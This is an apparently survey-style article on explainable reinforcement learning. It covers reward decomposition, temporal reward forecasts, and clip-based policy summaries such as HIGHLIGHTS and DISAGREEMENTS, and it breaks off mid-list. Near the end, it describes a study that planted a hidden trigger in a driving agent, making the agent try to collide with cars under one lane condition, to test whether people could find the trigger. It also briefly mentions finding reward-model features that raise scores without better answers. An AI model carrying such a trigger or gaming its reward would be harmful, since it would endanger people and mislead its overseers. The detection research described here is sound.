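# Explainable reinforcement learning and the reverse-engineering of agents' networks: methods, evidence and reliability

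## What is there to explain about a reinforcement learning agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Agents trained this way have beaten people at Go and poker, and engineers have tried the method on robots, cars and medical treatment planning. The rule an agent uses to choose an action in each situation is called its policy. In most recent systems the policy is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose numerical settings, called weights, are learned in training rather than written by a person.

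Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL) is the study of how to make an agent's decisions understandable to people. Its methods range from video clips of revealing moments to small decision trees that imitate the agent's network. XRL overlaps with mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers study neural networks of any kind, looking for the computation that produces their behaviour. They examine both the weights and the activations, which are the values that pass through the network as it runs.

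Explainable reinforcement learning and mechanistic interpretability have different histories. Programs that could explain their conclusions date from the expert systems of the 1970s, such as MYCIN, which advised doctors. *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)* (Bekkemoen, 2023) links the revival of interest to the success of deep networks in image recognition in 2012. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) traces the interest in explaining agents to a programme on explainable AI launched in 2017 by DARPA, the research agency of the US military. Mechanistic interpretability developed through attempts to trace computations inside image classifiers and, later, language models. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) likens its practitioners to naturalists. Researchers can read every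 weight of a network exactly and still not know how it does its task, so they form hypotheses and run experiments on it.

### A small world with treasure in it

*Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook by Sutton and Barto (2018), describes a loop in which an agent observes a state and selects an action at each time step. One step later, the agent receives a numerical reward and enters a new state. The mathematical form of this loop, a Markov decision process, consists of the possible states and actions, the probabilities that actions lead from one state to another, and the rewards.

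The Treasure Grid is a convenient example. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) proposes this six-by-six board as a test bed. A large treasure gives a reward of 10, a small one gives 1 and a pit gives −5. The state is the agent's square, and the actions are moves in the four directions. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose an episode (one run from start to finish) ends when the agent reaches a treasure or pit. One row has the small treasure in column 1 and the large one in column 6. The agent is in column 2 of that row, directly above a pit, and no other pit is near.

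The agent's task is to maximise its return, the sum of its future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, walking right reaches the large treasure on the fourth step and is worth 10 × 0.99³, or about 9.70. Stepping left is worth 1. These numbers are Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected total discounted future reward from taking that action and then following a given policy. The values in the table are for an agent that makes the best possible moves after the first.

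| First move from column 2 | Q-value, γ = 0.99 | Q-value, γ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Right | 9.70 | 0.27 |
| Up | 9.51 | 0.09 |
| Down | −5.00 | −5.00 |

With a discount factor of γ = 0.3, the agent takes the small treasure instead of one worth ten times as much four squares away. Rachum and colleagues list this setting among the faults they plan to plant in agents on purpose. They also list reward clipping during training, which can make large and small treasures count alike. If both count as 1, walking right is worth only 0.97 even with γ = 0.99, so the agent still steps left, and watching it do so doesn't show which fault it has.

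No agent starts out with such a table. In Q-learning, one of the basic algorithms, it fills the table in from experience by the rule

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α sets the size of the correction. Let every entry begin at zero, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.99. The first time the agent steps from column 5 onto the large treasure, the entry for that step rises to 5. The next time it moves from column 4 to column 5 it receives no reward at all, yet the entry for that move rises to about 2.48, because the square it reaches now has a good move available. Value spreads backwards from the treasure, one square at a time.

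The finished table for this grid has at most 144 entries, and a person can see why the agent goes left by looking up the row. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) gives such a table as its simplest example of a readable policy. A table is impractical when the state is a camera image, so deep reinforcement learning replaces it with a neural network. A deep Q-network takes in a state and outputs the Q-values of all actions at once (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025, *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*). Other algorithms train a network to output the probability of each action directly. With either kind of network, a person can no longer look up the row, or at least can no longer see the reasons behind its numbers.

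### Why tools for classifiers fall short

A policy network superficially resembles a classifier, a network that sorts inputs into categories, because both take in many features and output one choice. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) acknowledge this similarity in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*. It allowed researchers to adopt tools such as saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input image that most affect the output. But a saliency map relates an action only to the current input, and much of what bears on an agent's action is not in that input.

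Their own example is another gridworld, in which the agent must pick up a key of any colour, carry it to the lock of the same colour and open it. Some squares are ice, where a step brings a large penalty with a small probability. If a user asks why the agent moved right, one good answer is that it picked up the blue key some time ago. Another is that the blue lock is in that direction, still many steps away. A third is that the route crosses ice and the agent prioritises speed over safety. The first cause is in the past, the second is in the future, and the third is a trade-off between objectives that can't be seen in any single square.

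A reinforcement learning agent also isn't told which action is correct, whereas a classifier learns from labelled examples. The agent in the Treasure Grid gets zero for each of its first two steps to the right, and has to work out from the eventual 10 which steps deserved credit. Designers often keep the reward sparse on purpose. Sutton and Barto advise rewarding a chess program only for winning, since a program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture them and still lose the game. Because the agent has no labelled examples, an explainer can't say that it was following one.

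The states an agent meets depend on its earlier actions. The short-sighted agent that starts in column 2 steps left, which ends the episode, so it never sees columns 3 to 5. With a classifier, examples are usually assumed to arrive independently of one another and of the classifier's answers. Gajcin and Dusparic point out that reinforcement learning also has no natural equivalent of a training set, which is awkward for explanation methods that rely on one. Whoever tests an explanation has to choose which states to test it on, and the result can depend on that choice.

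### What the question is about

The target of an explanation is what it explains, which for a reinforcement learning agent may be one action, a whole run, the policy or the goal. There is no agreed way to classify these targets. Vouros (2023), in *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separates explaining an outcome (what the agent does in a particular state) from explaining a whole model, which may be the policy or the objectives. Milani and colleagues sort methods by whether they show the features behind an action, the influence of training and the environment, or long-term behaviour. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviews more than 250 papers and classifies methods by what they explain and how. His targets are the policy, a sequence of interactions and a single action.

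*BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) draws five targets from these three surveys and counts the papers under each, excluding work meant mainly to build trust, verify safety or summarise policies. The questions below express these targets in terms of the Treasure Grid.

| Target | Example question | Vouros | Milani and colleagues | Saulières | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Why did the agent step left just now? | Outcome | Feature importance | Action | 105 |
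| Trajectory | Which steps in this episode led it into the pit? | – | – | Sequence | 11 |
| Policy | How does it choose its moves in general? | Policy | Readable policies; policy level | Policy | 192 |
| Objective | What is it optimising? | Objectives | – | – | 3 |
| Learning | How did training make it short-sighted? | – | Learning process and environment | – | 17 |

Of the 328 entries, 297 concern policies or single actions, and very few concern objectives. The boundaries between categories are partly a matter of taste, though. Milani and colleagues classify decision-tree policies under feature importance, because the tree shows which features determined each action. Saulières classifies them under policy, because the method produces a readable policy, from which the explanation of any single action follows.

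In *BXRL*, Rachum and colleagues argue that all five rows leave out behaviour, in the sense of a recurring pattern. They imagine a music recommender that plays "The Final Countdown" in response to a tenth of all requests. Each play is a reasonable choice, so no single action needs explaining, while an explanation of the whole policy would obscure the repetition with details of everything the recommender does well. They propose a behaviour measure, a number that expresses how strongly a policy shows a chosen pattern.

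Whatever the target, a "why" question usually implies a comparison between what happened and some alternative, which philosophers call the fact and the foil. What counts as an answer depends on the foil. If we ask why the agent with γ = 0.3 went left rather than right, the answer is its heavy discounting, which shrinks the value of the large treasure to 0.27. The discounting is irrelevant if we ask why it went left rather than down, because the answer is then the pit. *BXRL* adopts the philosopher Peter Lipton's condition that an explanation should cite a cause present in the history of the fact and absent from that of the foil. For example, oxygen in a barn doesn't explain why the barn burned when the buildings around it did not, because they contained oxygen too.

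### Four routes to an answer

The most direct route is to train a policy that people can read, such as a small tree, a list of rules or an equation. Saulières counts 54 works that do this. The inputs must be readable too, because a tree that branches on the brightness of single pixels would not help a reader. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Glanois et al., 2024) therefore treats interpretable inputs as a separate part of the problem.

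Everything else is post-hoc explanation, which explains an agent that has already been trained. Some post-hoc methods use only the agent's behaviour, without looking inside the network. A researcher records what the agent does, or changes its input and checks whether its action changes.

A surrogate is a simpler model that imitates the agent, and people interpret it in the agent's place. It usually learns like a classifier, with the agent's states as inputs and the agent's actions as labels. Milani and colleagues caution that any surrogate explains an approximation of the original policy rather than the policy itself.

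A mechanistic explanation describes how the network's parts compute the agent's behaviour. Researchers have attempted one for an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Ayonrinde and Jaburi set four conditions for such an explanation. It must concern the network itself rather than the larger software system around it. It must refer to things actually present in the network rather than convenient fictions. It must trace cause to effect without gaps, and an experiment must be able to prove it wrong.

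Under the criteria that Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt, a Treasure Grid network represents the direction of the large treasure only if its activations carry that information. A researcher can check this with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a chosen concept from the activations. The network must also use the information, so that erasing it harms performance. Finally, it must be possible to make the network act on a false direction by writing that direction into its activations. The last two checks are activation interventions, in which the researcher changes internal values while the network runs and observes what it does. A display of weights or activations alone falls well short of meeting these criteria. Vouros calls such a display model inspection and notes that it may not yield any understanding of the policy or its objectives.

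### Fidelity, explanatory faithfulness and simulatability

Fidelity is how often a surrogate chooses the same action as the agent on a stated set of states, and it can change with the set. Take the agent with γ = 0.3 and the surrogate rule "walk to the nearest treasure". Both go left in column 2 and right in columns 4 and 5. They differ in column 3, where the small treasure is two steps away and worth 0.3, while the large one is three steps away and worth 0.9. The agent goes right there and the surrogate goes left. Fidelity is therefore 75 per cent over the row's four open squares, but 100 per cent over the squares the agent visits when it starts in column 2. Usage in the literature is looser. Cheng and colleagues, for instance, describe fidelity tests in which researchers remove the features or moments that an explanation marks as critical and measure how far the agent's performance drops.

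Explanatory faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes the steps the network computes, beyond matching its outputs. The rule "go left in column 2, otherwise go right" agrees with the agent on all four squares. The network might choose those moves by estimating two discounted values and comparing them, or it might have stored one move per square. The rule has perfect fidelity either way. Under Ayonrinde and Jaburi's more precise definition, the intermediate values that the explanation predicts at each layer should closely match the network's activations there.

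Simulatability is how easily a person can work out by hand what a model will do. The one-line rule scores well, but a tree with thousands of branches scores badly, even if every branch is legible and its fidelity is perfect. Rachum and colleagues see fidelity measures and simulatability tests as resting on rival ideas of what it means to understand an agent: having a simpler model that gives similar results, and being able to predict what the agent will do. They propose a further idea, that a person who understands a mechanism can repair it.

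### Who is asking, and what they can see

Developers mostly want to know why an agent fails. They have the weights, the training code and the reward function, and usually a simulator for replaying events, so they can use all four routes.

Operators work alongside the agent, for example in air traffic management. Vouros writes mainly with them in mind. They have to judge when to trust the agent and when to take control, and they need its objectives and limits explained in the terms of their own field. Knowing where the numbers come from helps them little, and they cannot use a long explanation in an emergency. They typically see the running system and whatever its makers chose to display.

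Lay users see less, often only the decision that affects them. Gajcin and Dusparic stress that these users want to know whether the decision was fair and what they could change to get a different one. Auditors and regulators want someone to be accountable. The law or the developer determines what they can access, which may be a log file or the weights.

Access to the agent limits the choice of method more than the usual labels suggest. Making a saliency map by blurring parts of the image only requires running the network on altered inputs, but making one from gradients (the sensitivity of the output to each input, calculated through the network) requires the network's parameters. Surveys class video summaries as "model-agnostic" (suited to any type of agent), but Gajcin and Dusparic note that current versions need the agent's Q-values to pick the clips, so an auditor who has only recordings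 of past episodes can't make these summaries. The auditor could still fit a surrogate to the recordings, but couldn't try the network on new inputs or intervene on its activations.

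## Which rewards is the agent trading off when it chooses an action?

A Q-value is a single number, and it gives no sign of what went into it. Many reward functions are sums of several terms. The reward for a Dota 2 agent, for instance, had more than ten, including kills, deaths and net worth. Training normally lumps these terms together, so the agent learns only about the total. Reward decomposition keeps them apart. The designer splits the reward into named components, and the agent learns a separate Q-value for each one:

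R(s, a) = Σ R_c(s, a)

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

Both sums run over the components c. The second follows from the first because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, but only if every Q_c refers to the same policy.

Suppose the designer of the Treasure Grid names three reward components: large treasure, small treasure and pit. With γ = 0.99, walking right from column 2 is worth 9.70 in large treasure and nothing in the other components, while stepping left is worth 1.00 in small treasure. By walking right, the agent gives up 1.00 in small treasure for 9.70 in large treasure. If the designer had combined both treasures into one component, the comparison would show a gain of 8.70 but not the trade-off.

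### Comparing two actions

Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, turn this comparison into a general method. Their reward difference explanation lists, for each component, how much better or worse action a₁ is than action a₂:

Δ_c(s, a₁, a₂) = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

On a bar chart of the differences, positive bars are reasons for choosing a₁ and negative bars are reasons against it. Subtracting removes whatever the agent would get from either action, so a reward component can have a large Q-value and still play no part in the choice.

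With ten or more components the chart becomes hard to read, so Juozapaitis and colleagues also define a minimal sufficient explanation, which keeps only the critical reasons on each side. Take a delivery robot that prefers one route to another, with these differences:

| Component | Difference | In the minimal explanation? |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | +4 | Yes, as a reason for |
| Safety | +3 | Yes, as a reason for |
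| Comfort | +0.5 | No |
| Time | −3 | Yes, as a reason against |
| Fuel | −2 | Yes, as a reason against |
| Noise | −0.2 | No |

The disadvantages add up to d = 3 + 2 + 0.2 = 5.2. The reasons for the action are the smallest set of positive components whose sum exceeds d. Goal alone gives 4, which is too little. Goal and safety together give 7, so the explanation includes these two and leaves out comfort.

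The explanation includes enough negative reasons to show why both positive reasons were needed. Without safety, the smaller of the two, the advantage would be v = 7 − 3 = 4, so the explanation keeps the fewest negative components whose magnitudes add up to more than 4. Time alone is only 3, but time and fuel together make 5, so noise is left out. The explanation is then that goal and safety outweigh time and fuel. If several sets with the same number of components qualify, the definition selects the one with the largest total.

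When actions are continuous, such as the torque on a robot's joint, there is no short list of alternatives whose values can be subtracted. For these actions, MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measure the influence of each reward component. They compute the direction in which a small change of action would most increase the total Q-value, compute it again without the component, and measure the difference. In one run of a simulated two-legged robot, the reward for moving forward had more influence than the penalty for falling except at two points, the first of which came when the robot was in danger of falling into a pit.

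### Whose future do the components describe?

To learn a component's Q-value, the agent needs an assumption about what it will do next. The hybrid reward architecture (HRA), which van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, lets each component assume its own best next action. It moves Q_c(s, a) towards

r_c + γ max Q_c(s′, a′),

which is the ordinary Q-learning target with one component's reward in place of the total. Juozapaitis and colleagues use a different rule, decomposed reward Q-learning (drQ). It first finds the action a⁺ with the highest total over all components in the next state, then moves every component towards

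r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a⁺).

The one-term difference between the two rules has large consequences. If an HRA agent with γ = 0.99 and fully learned values is in column 5 of the Treasure Grid, next to the large treasure, stepping right brings 10 and ends the episode. For a step left, the large-treasure component is worth 10 × 0.99² = 9.80, because an agent rewarded only for the large treasure would turn back immediately. The small-treasure component is worth 0.99³ = 0.97, because an agent rewarded only for the small treasure would keep going left. The sum is 10.77, which is more than 10, so the agent steps left. In column 4, the same calculation favours stepping right, at 10.86. The agent therefore moves back and forth between the two squares and collects nothing. Its bars still show future reward from both treasures, although no agent could collect both because either one ends the episode.

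Juozapaitis and colleagues saw something very similar in a gridworld, where an HRA agent directly below a treasure kept walking into a wall until time ran out. Its bars showed that it expected to collect some gold elsewhere as well as the treasure. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, HRA never learned to land. Near a crash it preferred to leave the engine off because, according to the bars, this would reduce fuel and other penalties.

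HRA was meant to speed up learning, and van Seijen and colleagues acknowledge that the policy it is trained toward is generally not optimal. Their agent still scored 25,304 points in Ms. Pac-Man from the standard start, against 15,693 for a human player. It learned how valuable each location was to a player moving at random. Components learned this way add up to a consistent total, but that total is for the random player rather than for the agent.

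So a good score is no evidence that the bars predict the rewards the agent will collect. The bars do show what went into the choice, because an HRA agent adds these numbers and takes the action with the largest sum. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) describes the bars for its HRA-style agents as reflecting the agents' true decision-making. That description is fair in the sense that each number counted towards the decision, but a reader can't safely treat a bar as a forecast of the reward to come.

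Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, showed that separate Q-learning for each component leads to suboptimal behaviour overall. Their remedy was Sarsa, which updates each component using the action the agent actually takes next. But during training, some of those actions are random exploration. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, trained an agent for a small strategy game this way. After training, it seemed never to attack a friendly unit unless it had no other option. Yet even for many attacks on enemies, its bars predicted heavy penalties for attacking friendly units, because they described the agent as it had behaved while exploring.

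| Update | Next action it assumes | Whose future the bars describe |
|---|---|---|
| HRA | Best for that component alone | A different single-minded agent for each bar |
| HRA, random version | Average over all actions | An agent that moves at random |
| Sarsa | The action taken in training | The agent while it was still exploring |
| drQ | Best for the sum | The trained agent |

Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that drQ's components converge to their correct values under the optimal policy if the values are stored in a table and the agent gets enough experience of every action in every state. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, but in their gridworld, where they could calculate the correct values, drQ's learned components ended up almost exactly right while HRA's stayed far off.

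The same question arises for human players. *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (2026) splits the value of footballers' actions into components, assuming that play continues as it did in the recorded matches. A pass may therefore have a low value only because players tend to waste the opportunities that follow it.

### When the rewards arrive

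Components show which rewards an agent expects, but not when. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, give the example of a drone that can go up to a treasure worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 each. With γ = 0.95 the Q-values are 3.26 and 3.52, which look much alike. Split by time step, they look very different:

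| Route | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |

The undiscounted rewards are equal. The drone goes down because the coins come sooner.

In temporal reward decomposition, the network outputs a list of expected rewards for each action instead of a single Q-value. The list has one entry for each of the next N steps and a final entry for all later rewards. A reward five steps away now will be four steps away after the next move, so the training rule compares each entry with the entry one place earlier in the next state's list, after discounting. Towers and colleagues found that training only the sum of the list, in the ordinary way, did not produce correct entries.

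An existing agent has no such list, so it needs retraining. Towers and colleagues used trained Atari agents as teachers. For each teacher, a new network learned first from a million steps of the teacher's stored experience and then from four million steps of its own play, which took about seven hours on one graphics processor. The new agent plays much like the original, but its list explains its own choices and applies to the original's only as far as the two agents agree.

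*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) leaves the agent unchanged and trains separate predictors to forecast what its policy will bring at each future step. The predictors can forecast each reward component separately, or the probability of an event such as a collision. They take no part in the agent's decisions, so even accurate forecasts may reveal nothing about what the agent's network computed.

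Any such forecast has to stop after some number of steps, H. Ruggeri and colleagues show that if no reward is larger than 1 in size, the value left out is at most γᴴ/(1 − γ). This guarantee is weak when the discount factor γ is close to 1. With γ = 0.99 and a forecast of 100 steps, the omitted part could be as large as 36.6, while the largest possible Q-value is 100.

### Does splitting the reward change the agent?

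Decomposing an agent's reward to understand its choices can make the agent perform worse. MacGlashan and colleagues ran the main test of this on eight simulated control tasks. They modified soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm in which one network chooses actions and others estimate Q-values to train it. Simply giving the Q-networks one output per reward component made the agents significantly worse.

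MacGlashan and colleagues traced the loss of performance to two causes. First, soft actor-critic keeps two Q-networks and uses the lower estimate to guard against overestimation. Taking the lower estimate separately for each component made the total too pessimistic, so they instead used all the components from whichever network had the lower total. Second, the components pulled the shared weights in conflicting directions. They dealt with this using CAGrad, which adjusts each update to help the component that is doing worst. With both changes, the decomposed agents slightly outperformed the originals on average, although their scores varied more. The decomposed agents did much better on the walking task with obstacles, but the researchers make no strong claim about when to expect such a gain.

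Smaller tests also suggest that decomposition does not harm performance. Septon and colleagues found that average reward on a simulated motorway stayed in the same range with decomposition. Towers and colleagues trained temporally decomposed students that scored 399 in Breakout (387 for the teacher), 1,444 in Space Invaders (1,324) and 2,756 in Ms. Pac-Man (2,433). The students had extra training, so their higher scores are not evidence that decomposition improves performance. Training ran about 10 per cent slower.

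However, an agent's behaviour can change while its average score stays the same, so none of these results shows that a decomposed agent makes the same choices as the agent it replaces.

### Who names the components?

Van Seijen and colleagues point out that a reward function has infinitely many decompositions. All of them add up to the same reward, but they can give different explanations. Suppose the designer of the delivery robot had split the goal reward into four stages worth +1 each. The robot and its choice would be the same, but the minimal explanation would now include safety and three of the four stages, and safety would be the largest bar on the chart.

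Some rewards have no obvious parts. A chess agent rewarded only for winning has one reward component, and splitting by time adds little if the reward always comes at the end. One response is to train a system to find the components, as Grimm and Singh (2019) do in *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions*. Their system looks for components such that an agent pursuing one doesn't collect another. The components have no names, so a person still has to work out what each one stands for.

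Reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training, also output a single number. *IR³* (2026) splits this score using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Because the reward model's last layer is linear, each feature raises or lowers the score by a definite amount. The method aims to find features that raise the score without improving the answer. It does not forecast later rewards, because it splits the immediate score rather than a Q-value.

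*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to identify and name the meaningful parts of a reward function from its program code, then rewrite the code to return each part separately. A simulator runs the trained policy forward and records each part at each step. The agent does not need retraining, and the forecasts describe its actual policy. The method requires the reward code and a simulator, so most people outside the company that built the agent cannot use it.

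Kim and colleagues tried the system on a controller for four connected water tanks. It chose the right kind of explanation for 97.5 per cent of test questions, but they didn't score the decomposition itself in their main experiments. The decomposition was also easy, since the reward was already a sum of three terms, two for water levels and one for abrupt changes to the pumps. A program could check that the rewritten parts add up to the original reward, which would catch coding errors but not a misleading name for a part. Language models have also begun to manage reward components during training, as in *Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning* (2025), though for faster learning rather than explanation.

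### What the bars leave out

Even a correct decomposition into sensibly named components shows only the rewards that the agent's network predicts, and those predictions may be wrong. Juozapaitis and colleagues found large positive values for components that could only be penalties, and traced them to small errors early in training that the learning rule had amplified. An undivided Q-value would have hidden this fault.

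The bars don't show how the network arrived at a prediction either. In an agent that picks the action with the highest total, they show only the final addition. In soft actor-critic, even that total doesn't directly determine the action, because a separate policy network chooses it and the Q-values only helped to train that network.

MacGlashan and colleagues ran into this gap in Lunar Lander. Their agent's forecast of the landing reward went flat just after touchdown, when it should have been rising. The bars showed which component was wrong, but the researchers had to study the simulator to learn why. The simulator gave the landing reward only after many steps in which the agent's inputs did not change, so the network had no information about how close the reward was. Adding an input that counted the time since the craft had stopped moving improved the forecast markedly.

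## Which moments of behaviour should a person watch to understand a policy?

Reward bars explain one choice at a time, and an agent may make thousands. Watching the agent would show how it behaves in general, but most of the footage would be dull. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, give the example of a self-driving car stuck in traffic for an hour. They compare the problem to sports scouting, where agencies cut a player's matches down to a short video.

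In policy summarisation, an algorithm selects k short trajectories from recordings of the agent. Each trajectory is a run of consecutive states together with the agent's actions in them. The number k is a budget that limits the time and attention required of the viewer. The methods differ mainly in their criteria for a good selection.

### How HIGHLIGHTS picks its clips

Amir and Amir's algorithm, HIGHLIGHTS, rates each state by how much depends on the choice of action there:

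I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

The maximum and minimum run over the available actions. A high value means the agent estimates that one wrong move would greatly reduce its future reward. Deciding whether to leave a motorway at the right exit is important in this sense, but choosing between two equally fast city streets is not.

The algorithm runs the agent in a simulator and keeps a list of up to k states. It adds states as they come until the list is full, and then adds a new state only if it is more important than the least important one on the list, which it replaces. The algorithm also saves the neighbouring steps, because a single frame means little to a viewer. In Amir and Amir's experiments, it went through 50 games and kept five clips of 40 states each, with ten states in each clip coming after the important one. To stop clips from overlapping, it skips 50 states after each addition,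 so it can miss a critical moment that closely follows a less critical one.

Suppose there is room for only one clip, and the agent meets these states:

| State | Q-values | Largest minus smallest | Best minus second-best |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 4.9, 4.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| B | 3, 2, −7 | 10 | 1 |
| C | 5, 4.9, −20 | 25 | 0.1 |

If the agent meets only A and B, HIGHLIGHTS keeps B, because the choice of action hardly matters in A, even though the expected reward is higher there. If the agent also meets C, HIGHLIGHTS keeps C instead of B, although the agent's real choice in C is between two nearly equal actions. Amir and Amir acknowledge this weakness, which gets worse when there are many actions, since an agent may never consider the worst of them. A later variant, shown in the last column, ignores the worst action and keeps B. The better measure depends on the viewer's purpose, because someone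 checking that the agent avoids disasters may well want to see C.

Important states also tend to resemble one another. Suppose the summary of a Pac-Man agent has room for two states and holds a narrow escape from a ghost (importance 10) and the eating of a power pellet (importance 4). The agent then makes another, nearly identical escape, with importance 9. HIGHLIGHTS would drop the pellet and show two escapes. The diversity version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares the new state's importance only with that of the most similar state in the summary. Since 9 is less than 10, it discards the new escape and keeps the pellet. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV therefore needs a way to measure how similar two states are.

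Amir and Amir tested the summaries on three Ms. Pac-Man agents with average scores of 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826. Forty people watched summaries of two agents at a time and chose one to play for them. With HIGHLIGHTS, their odds of picking the better agent were about 12 times as high as with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The opening clips misled people, perhaps because the best agent took more risks early in the game. In a second study, with 48 people, the diversity version worked better than the original for the hardest comparison, between the two weaker agents.

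### Clips for a viewer who fills in the rest

HIGHLIGHTS takes no account of how viewers get from a few clips to a picture of the whole policy. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, make this step the criterion. They look for the set T of k state-action pairs that maximises

ρ(π̂(T, M), π),

where π is the agent's policy and M is a model of how the viewer generalises. The policy such a viewer would infer from the summary is π̂(T, M), and ρ measures how similar it is to the real one.

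They tried two models of the viewer. An imitating viewer expects the agent to do whatever it did in the most similar state the viewer was shown. A goal-inferring viewer uses inverse reinforcement learning to work out which rewards would make the agent's actions sensible, then plans with those rewards to predict what the agent will do.

A viewer who infers the agent's goals needs different clips from one who imitates its moves. In the Treasure Grid, suppose the agent with γ = 0.99 turns away from the small treasure next to it and walks to the large one. A goal-inferring viewer who knows the discount factor can conclude that the large treasure is worth more, because otherwise the agent would have taken the nearer one. This conclusion helps the viewer predict moves all over the board, while an imitating viewer has learned only about one row.

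Lage and colleagues first tested simulated viewers in a gridworld, a small Pac-Man maze and a simulator of HIV treatment. Viewers usually reconstructed the agent's policy much less well when the clips had been chosen for a different kind of viewer. With one gridworld summary made for goal inference, a goal-inferring viewer predicted 91 per cent of the actions in unseen states, but an imitating viewer predicted only 24 per cent. In Pac-Man, though, the goal-inferring viewer did about as well with clips made for imitation. In the HIV simulator, an imitating viewer given the wrong kind of clips predicted individual actions badly, but its policy still earned nearly as much reward as the agent's.

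The results for people were more mixed. Each of 147 participants saw one summary and predicted nine further actions. In the HIV task, 78 per cent described making their predictions by something like imitation. Accuracy there was 45 per cent with the imitation summary and 33 per cent with the other, against 25 per cent for guessing. In the gridworld, the type of summary made no difference (38 and 37 per cent). The viewers' own approach seemed to matter more, since those who described inferring a goal scored 66 per cent and those who described imitating scored 27 per cent. Some thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although they had been told that it navigated only by tile colour. A designer can choose clips to suit a model of how viewers reason, but has little control over whether real viewers reason that way.

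### Clips for a particular question

A person choosing between two agents needs to know where they differ. Amitai and Amir (2022) argue in *I Don't Think So* that separate HIGHLIGHTS summaries may not reveal this, because two capable agents often have the same important moments and act alike in them.

Their algorithm, DISAGREEMENTS, lets one agent play and checks at every step what the other would do. Where the two differ, the simulator runs the other agent from that state for a few steps, records the result and then goes back. The agents later swap roles. To rank the disagreements, the algorithm compares the states s₁ and s₂ that the agents reach at the end of their separate paths:

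|V(s₁) − V(s₂)|

Here V is the sum of both agents' valuations of a state, after rescaling each agent's Q-values to a common range. If the agents value one end state at 0.9 and 0.8 and the other at 0.3 and 0.2, the disagreement scores 1.7 − 0.5 = 1.2. If one agent overtakes a car on the left and the other on the right, and they end up in the same place, the disagreement scores zero, even if each agent gave the other's move a very low Q-value.

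In a study with 74 people, these summaries made it easier to pick the better player of the arcade game Frogger in all three comparisons. Viewers of HIGHLIGHTS summaries had called the best agent indecisive, apparently because of a single clip in which its frog leapt between logs. In a second study, 45 people judged which of two driving agents showed more of some trait, such as keeping its distance, and the summaries gave no consistent advantage. Saulières counts only two works on comparing policies in this way.

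Other questions come up only while watching. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) presents a tool that lets users request clips by describing how they start, how they end and what happens in between. For example, a user can ask for clips in which the agent starts in lane 1 behind another car, is not behind a car at some point along the way, and ends in lane 4. The system translates the user's menu choices into a formula of temporal logic (a formal language for statements such as "eventually" and "until") and searches a library of recordings for matches. An expert must first define terms such as "behind". Of 40 people who tried the tool, some confused "behind" with "in front of" or ignored the condition on the middle of the clip, and these two mistakes accounted for about 90 per cent of wrong answers.

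Amitai and colleagues also gave 13 graduate students a car with a planted fault. Whenever it was in lane 2 with another car in the lane below, it began trying to collide with other cars. Four of the eight students with ASQ-IT identified the exact trigger, as did one of the five with HIGHLIGHTS. The HIGHLIGHTS group had started with better guesses, but three of its members abandoned the right answer. They couldn't request clips to test it, and HIGHLIGHTS tended to show the moments before a crash without the event that triggered it. With so few people the result is suggestive at best, but it is what one would expect from a method that ranks states by how much is at stake rather than by what caused the problem.

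An operator has yet another question, which is when to take control. Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, argue that reconstructing the whole policy is the wrong aim here. A car that drifts between lanes on an empty road may do so often, but the driver has no need to intervene. They propose three ways to score a set of clips:

- how far the clips reduce uncertainty about the agent's Q-values
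- how accurately a model trained only on the clips estimates those Q-values
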